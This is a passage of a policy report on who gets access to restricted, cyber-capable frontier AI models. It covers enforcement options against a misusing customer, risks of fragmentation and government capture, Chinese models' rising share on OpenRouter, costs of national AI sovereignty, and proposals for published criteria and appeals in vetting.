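| Danish company | Network records or a report from staff | Cancel the key, discipline the manager and tell OpenAI | Its contract with OpenAI; Danish employment law |
| OpenAI | Unusual targets or patterns of use | Suspend the Danish company and claim losses from it | The contract |
| US Commerce Department | A report from OpenAI or a whistleblower | Seek penalties if a licence requirement applies | Export law |
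| Danish authorities | A complaint or an inspection | Investigate the transfer of certain hacking tools or knowledge to Brazil | EU rules on dual-use exports |
| Brazilian police | A complaint from the port | Question the team, seize computers and ask other countries for evidence | Brazilian criminal law |

OpenAI could act fastest, because it could suspend access without first settling whether the sister company's staff count as the customer's own personnel. A claim for damages would be harder, since OpenAI would have to prove that the Danish company had broken the contract. OpenAI could not bring a contract claim against the Brazilian company, because the two have no contract.

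The Commerce Department's position depends on the question about hosted models. If no licence requirement covers the model, the department has no clear basis for acting. But if Lutnick had issued another directive with June's exemption for listed organisations and their foreign employees, and only the Danish company were listed, its Brazilian engineers would be exempt but its sister company's engineers would not. If remote use also counted as an export, OpenAI could be strictly liable even though the Danish company had deceived it.

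The Brazilian sister company's ownership could also matter. The US chip rules that extend to a Chinese parent's foreign subsidiaries do not cover access to models, but the 50% ownership rule might apply if a blacklisted company owned at least half of the sister company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended that rule through 9 November 2026 and left open an extension, so the parties would have to check whether the rule was in force.

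European law could apply even if the United States did nothing. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, sending controlled software or technology electronically to a country outside the EU counts as an export. The regulation's control list includes some technology for developing intrusion software, with exceptions for reporting flaws and responding to incidents. If the Danish company sent detailed instructions for building such software to Brazil, it might need a Danish export licence. Ordinary advice on repairing the port's systems would probably not need one.

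In Brazil, the most important fact is whether the port agreed to the test. If it did not, the team may have committed a crime by breaking in. Brazil, Denmark and the United States all belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which gives their authorities a way to preserve and exchange evidence, including OpenAI's records. If the port did agree, the Brazilian team may have broken no criminal law, and OpenAI might be the only outside party with clear power to stop the team.

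## Who is left out, and how can they contest a decision?

A provider can stop a dishonest user abroad by closing their account, but it can just as easily close an honest user's account or refuse to open one. RUSI warned in June 2026 of three risks from this power. Access could become fragmented if every company and government makes its own rules, and exclusive if those rules shut out whole groups, especially countries other than the United States. It could also be open to capture if each company bargains with governments on its own and they can therefore shape what it offers.

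### Fragmentation and capture

A security company that wants restricted models from both OpenAI and Anthropic has to pass two sets of checks, and neither approval is known to count towards the US government's lists of trusted partners. According to RUSI, some security researchers with access said they did not understand what kind of access they had received or how freely they could test a model. RUSI accepts that there are good reasons for tiers of access, such as vetting experts and managing liability, but objects that nobody has settled who sets them, "on what published criteria, and with what recourse".

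One advantage of separate schemes is that Anthropic may still accept an honest researcher whom OpenAI wrongly rejects. Companies could keep making their own decisions but avoid much of the confusion between schemes by agreeing on what each level of access means and what evidence it requires.

RUSI considers capture the more serious risk. A company that negotiates alone has little leverage, and Anthropic had even less in June because it was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a "supply chain risk". Companies also have commercial reasons to cooperate, since close ties to the US security establishment can bring government contracts. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that developers now do what officials want without a legal order, partly for fear of provoking something worse. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request fits this description.

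Some companies have promised to resist government pressure. Microsoft, for example, has told European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe, though it has not had to do so. RUSI thinks a shared standard for access would give companies more political weight when they resist, but would not remove the pressure.

Large companies can also gain from a close relationship with government. In September, more than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. Stan reports that officials had previewed it for selected technology companies but generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories, which can plan their releases around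 rules their competitors haven't seen. The immediate harm is probably small, because the framework reportedly covers only state-of-the-art closed models, which few small companies make. The harm would be greater for a small developer whose next model might cross the threshold.

### Small firms, independent researchers and poorer countries

Vetting favours applicants who already have credentials. OpenAI normally admits only businesses to its upper tier, so an independent researcher who finds flaws in widely used software can usually get only the lower tier, which gives little extra help with the most advanced tasks.

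Small firms can apply as businesses, but they face as much work as large ones. If the application and the required security changes took 60 hours, a bank with 500 security staff would hardly notice, while a firm with one security specialist would lose that person for a week and a half.

OpenAI's subsidies and partner programme ease this burden, as does the executive order's support for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These measures do more for small organisations than for independent researchers, who want to use the model themselves. Nobody has published refusal rates by applicant size, so it is unclear whether small firms are rejected more often or are less likely to apply.

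Almost no poorer countries are known to have access. The Financial Times lists 14 countries with new Project Glasswing members. None are in Africa or Latin America, and only India is not a high-income country. The list is incomplete, since Anthropic counted more than 15 countries. The distribution of access does not match where cyberattacks do the most damage. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after criminals attacked its government with ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays.

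Such a country might have more urgent needs than a restricted model. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI-assisted attacks have so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They think fixing these would almost certainly protect a poor country more than spending the same money on training a model. But lack of access matters more as attackers' models improve, especially for organisations with old systems and few staff, which struggle to adopt AI defences.

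Many of these countries are looking for alternatives. RUSI lists regional projects such as Latam-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia and UlizaLlama in Africa. Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America.

### Did the June cut-off drive buyers to Chinese models?

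*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that foreign governments and businesses learned from the US directive of 12 June that depending on American AI is a risk. It points out that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model without borders. Japan's Sakana AI advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". But Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 before the directive, and the advertisements don't show how customers responded, only what sellers thought would appeal to them.

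The most widely quoted evidence about customers comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use hundreds of models through one account. It counts tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Three sources cover different parts of the period:

- Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, measured Chinese open-weight models' share of all OpenRouter tokens up to November 2025.
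- The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, based on a CNBC report about US companies, gives figures for 2026.
- Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* adds up the tokens of the nine most popular models each week.

| Period | Chinese models' position on OpenRouter | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | As little as 1.2% of weekly tokens | Aubakirova and colleagues |
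| November 2024 to November 2025 | 13% on average, and nearly 30% in some weeks | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| From 8 February 2026 | More than 30% every week, and up to 46% | The Decoder |
| Week ending 3 May 2026 | Start of a 30-week lead among the top nine models | Calculated from Yicai Global |
| Week ending 22 November 2026 | 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, from six models | Yicai Global |

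The shift began well before the directive. Chinese models had been gaining for more than a year and had led the weekly ranking for almost six weeks when Anthropic switched off Fable 5.

The percentages depend on which models are counted in the total. In the November week, the six Chinese models had 85% of the tokens used by the top nine models, but 53% of all tokens on the platform. Graylin and Rosenwasser's figure of 61% also covers only the top models, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier shares of all traffic.

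Price explains much of the change. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens, compared with $5.00 for GPT-5.5, which made the American model about 36 times as expensive. Most company work does not need the most capable model, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Digital Today linked the mid-June gap between American and Chinese models to US companies moving customers off flat-rate subscriptions. WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* reports that American start-ups also switched to save money.

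The directive may still have sped up the change. Chinese models continued to gain after June, but they were also improving, and developers were running many more AI agents, which use large numbers of tokens. Comparing customers inside and outside the United States before and after 12 June could help separate these causes. If fear of a cut-off mattered, foreign customers should have switched faster than American ones. OpenRouter could make this comparison because it has its customers' billing locations, but the published figures don't include it.

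Token counts also overstate how much business has moved. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) shows open-weight models from all countries rising from 31% of tokens in early December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026. Seven Chinese developers accounted for 83% of open-weight tokens, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). Yet closed models received nearly three-quarters of spending on the platform. One reason is that agents often run on cheap models and read the same material repeatedly. In October the average agent request used 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a human user.

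OpenRouter's data also cover only part of the market, leaving out customers who buy directly from a developer, use a model through a large cloud company or run one on their own computers. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites spending data from Ramp, a payments company, that show a smaller shift. Among businesses that pay for AI, the share paying for platforms that offer open-source and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, and Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated.

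This blind spot matters most for the argument about cut-offs, because a foreign hospital that feared losing access would be safest running a downloaded model on its own computers, where OpenRouter could not count it. Downloads give a rough idea of this kind of use. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, but warns that downloads do not necessarily lead to products or revenue.

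The evidence supports a modest version of the claim. Buyers were already moving to Chinese models because they were cheap, and the directive gave foreign buyers another reason. None of these figures shows whether security teams switched for the advanced cyber work that restricted models do best.

### What a country can replace

After the directive, several governments had more reason to want AI that the United States could not switch off. The European Commission announced measures to develop European AI tools and infrastructure, and British companies including BAE Systems and Babcock planned what they called a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

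An August 2026 paper by Woodward and Rogoyski examined how far such plans could succeed. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, and the 50 top-ranked foundation models all come from those two countries. Most national programmes also rely on foreign partners, usually American ones. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly committed about $148 billion to AI since 2024, but it still depends on American chips and had to accept limits on its cooperation with China.

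Training costs explain why so few countries can catch up. The cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. If that continued, a country that could afford one frontier run today would need about 12 times the budget for one in two years. Reaching a fixed level of ability gets cheaper, however, because better methods halve the computing required about every eight months. Woodward and Rogoyski write that "a determined state can always build last year's model". After two years, a country could match today's model with an eighth of the computing, but the leaders would have moved on.

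They recommend that most countries pay for narrower kinds of independence.

| What a country wants | Can it provide this itself? | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computers at home that run open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Yes, though usually with imported chips | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Control over its data and power to audit AI systems | Yes | Modest, mainly for laws and institutions |
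| Models adapted to its languages and needs | Yes, by building on open-weight models | Less than $10 million per model |
| People who can test and operate models | Yes | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| A new frontier model that keeps pace with the leaders | No, except for the United States and China | More than $1 billion per training run by 2027 |
| Guaranteed access to American frontier models | No; it has to negotiate | Depends on the bargain |

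Britain has invested in most of the items in the first four rows. It has a respected testing institute, growing public computing capacity and plans for an open-weight national model. But its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, compared with 130 to 180 for a typical frontier training cluster. British users lost access in June like everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining weakness is mainly diplomatic.

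An open-weight model can serve as a fallback, but only if a country prepares for it. Moonshot AI recommended running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips, which a small agency is unlikely to have. Someone who uses a Chinese model through an American hosting company can still lose access if the US government intervenes. In July, 179 start-up founders and companies objected to restrictions on Chinese open-weight models that the government was reportedly considering.

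Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably in different countries, to keep a copy of an open-weight model on local computers, and to practise switching to it. At the time, they considered open-weight models clearly weaker at cyber tasks. This fallback has since become more useful. AISI has found that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Mythos 5 on some tests.

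### The case for leaving some people out

A scheme that keeps dangerous capabilities from attackers will also exclude some honest applicants, because no provider can identify every honest one. Some critics accept the security case. Leicht would tolerate considerably more misuse so that more of the world could benefit from frontier AI, but calls the national security risks "very real" and expects governments to act on them.

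Even temporary restrictions can keep a user behind if that user has to wait for every new model. Supporters of restriction can argue that the waits are short, since the GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days and open-weight models usually catch up within months. But ENISA received Mythos 5 after Anthropic had launched its successor, so the agency remained behind. Woodward and Rogoyski make a similar point about export controls, which can do real harm for months or years even if they eventually fail.

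People without access can still benefit when others have it. If a browser's developers use a restricted model to find and fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in countries that no scheme covers. A scheme with few places can therefore protect the most people by giving those places to the maintainers of widely used software. But this does not help with problems specific to one organisation, such as a hospital's badly configured network or a flaw in a bank's private payment software.

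Secrecy also has a security purpose, because a provider that publishes everything it looks for shows attackers how to pass its checks. If it announced that it flags accounts created less than 30 days before applying, attackers would open accounts and wait 30 days before applying. Other requirements are safe to publish because they are hard to meet even for someone who knows about them. An attacker who learns that a provider values years of published security research still has to produce that research or steal the identity of someone who has. Providers can therefore explain what they require without revealing every signal they use to detect fraud.

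### What accountability would require

An accountable scheme would publish its criteria where it safely can, give reasons for refusals, offer an appeal to someone other than the original decision-maker, give notice before withdrawing access, and report how many applicants it admits and refuses. The table compares OpenAI's programme and the US government's decisions with these requirements.

| Requirement | OpenAI | US government |
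|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Partly: it lists the factors it considers but not how it weighs them | Two broad aims for choosing trusted partners; the framework is unpublished and its test is classified |
| Reasons for refusal | Support staff cannot give details of a failed identity check | No public explanation of which organisations made the June lists or why |
| Independent appeal | None in the contract for organisations; support staff cannot overrule a failed identity check | Courts have only a limited role in reviewing export control decisions |
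| Notice before withdrawal | No notice period in the contract, though it announced new security requirements in advance | Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the June directive |
| Public counts | No refusal figures in its April and August announcements | Approximate sizes of two approved lists, with no refusal figures |

Anthropic publishes its tiers, its caps on users and some of its security requirements, but keeps sole discretion to narrow or withdraw access. For its highest tier, the company and the US government review each applicant together, so a refused applicant may not know which of them objected. An appeals panel with power only over Anthropic could not help someone the government had rejected.

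Governments already meet several of these requirements in other fields. Before an EU customs authority refuses a company trusted-trader status, it must normally explain why and let the company respond. The company can then appeal a refusal, ultimately to an independent body. Governments can also give partial explanations in security cases. In 2014 a US court ruled that the process for challenging a place on the No Fly List was unconstitutional, because people could not find out whether they were on it or why. The US government now tells citizens and permanent residents who use its complaints process whether they are listed, and can give them an unclassified summary of the reasons.

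Some European applicants may already have a right to challenge an automated refusal. The GDPR gives people safeguards, including human review, against decisions made entirely by software that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Someone who looks for software flaws for a living could argue that failing OpenAI's identity check has such an effect, but a court might not agree.

Appeals can also make vetting more accurate. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 applicants, the check wrongly flagged 9,999 honest people, correctly flagged 95 malicious ones and admitted 5. Suppose everyone who was flagged appeals, and the reviewer accepts 95% of the honest people and 5% of the malicious ones. About 9,500 honest people would get access, but the number of malicious users would double to about 10. That may be acceptable for help with ordinary code review but not for a model that can attack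 live systems, so the most dangerous tiers need stricter reviewers.

The reviewer would have to be independent of the original decision-maker. Companies could fund a joint panel for their own refusals, like the neutral board Stanford researchers have proposed for choosing early users. Government decisions need a different check. Leicht wants to divide power between intelligence and civilian agencies, and between the president and Congress, so that no single agency controls both the evidence and the decision. Under the executive order, the NSA director now has a central role in deciding which models count as dangerous.

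A provider can't always give notice before ending access, since it must be able to close a stolen account at once. It could still explain the closure within a day and have someone else review it within a week. When the reason is less urgent, such as a rule change, the provider could give a hospital several weeks to switch to another model. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate similar protections, including published criteria, consultation before restrictions, exemptions for allies, and remedies when access ends.

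The easiest change would be for providers to publish totals, which they can do without naming anyone. They could break down applications, refusals, withdrawals and successful appeals by country and by size of organisation. A high refusal rate for small firms would show where to investigate, though it would not prove that the checks were unfair, since more of those firms might have poor security. RUSI suggests that companies and governments agree on minimum disclosures now and develop formal standards later, because the standards will take much longer.
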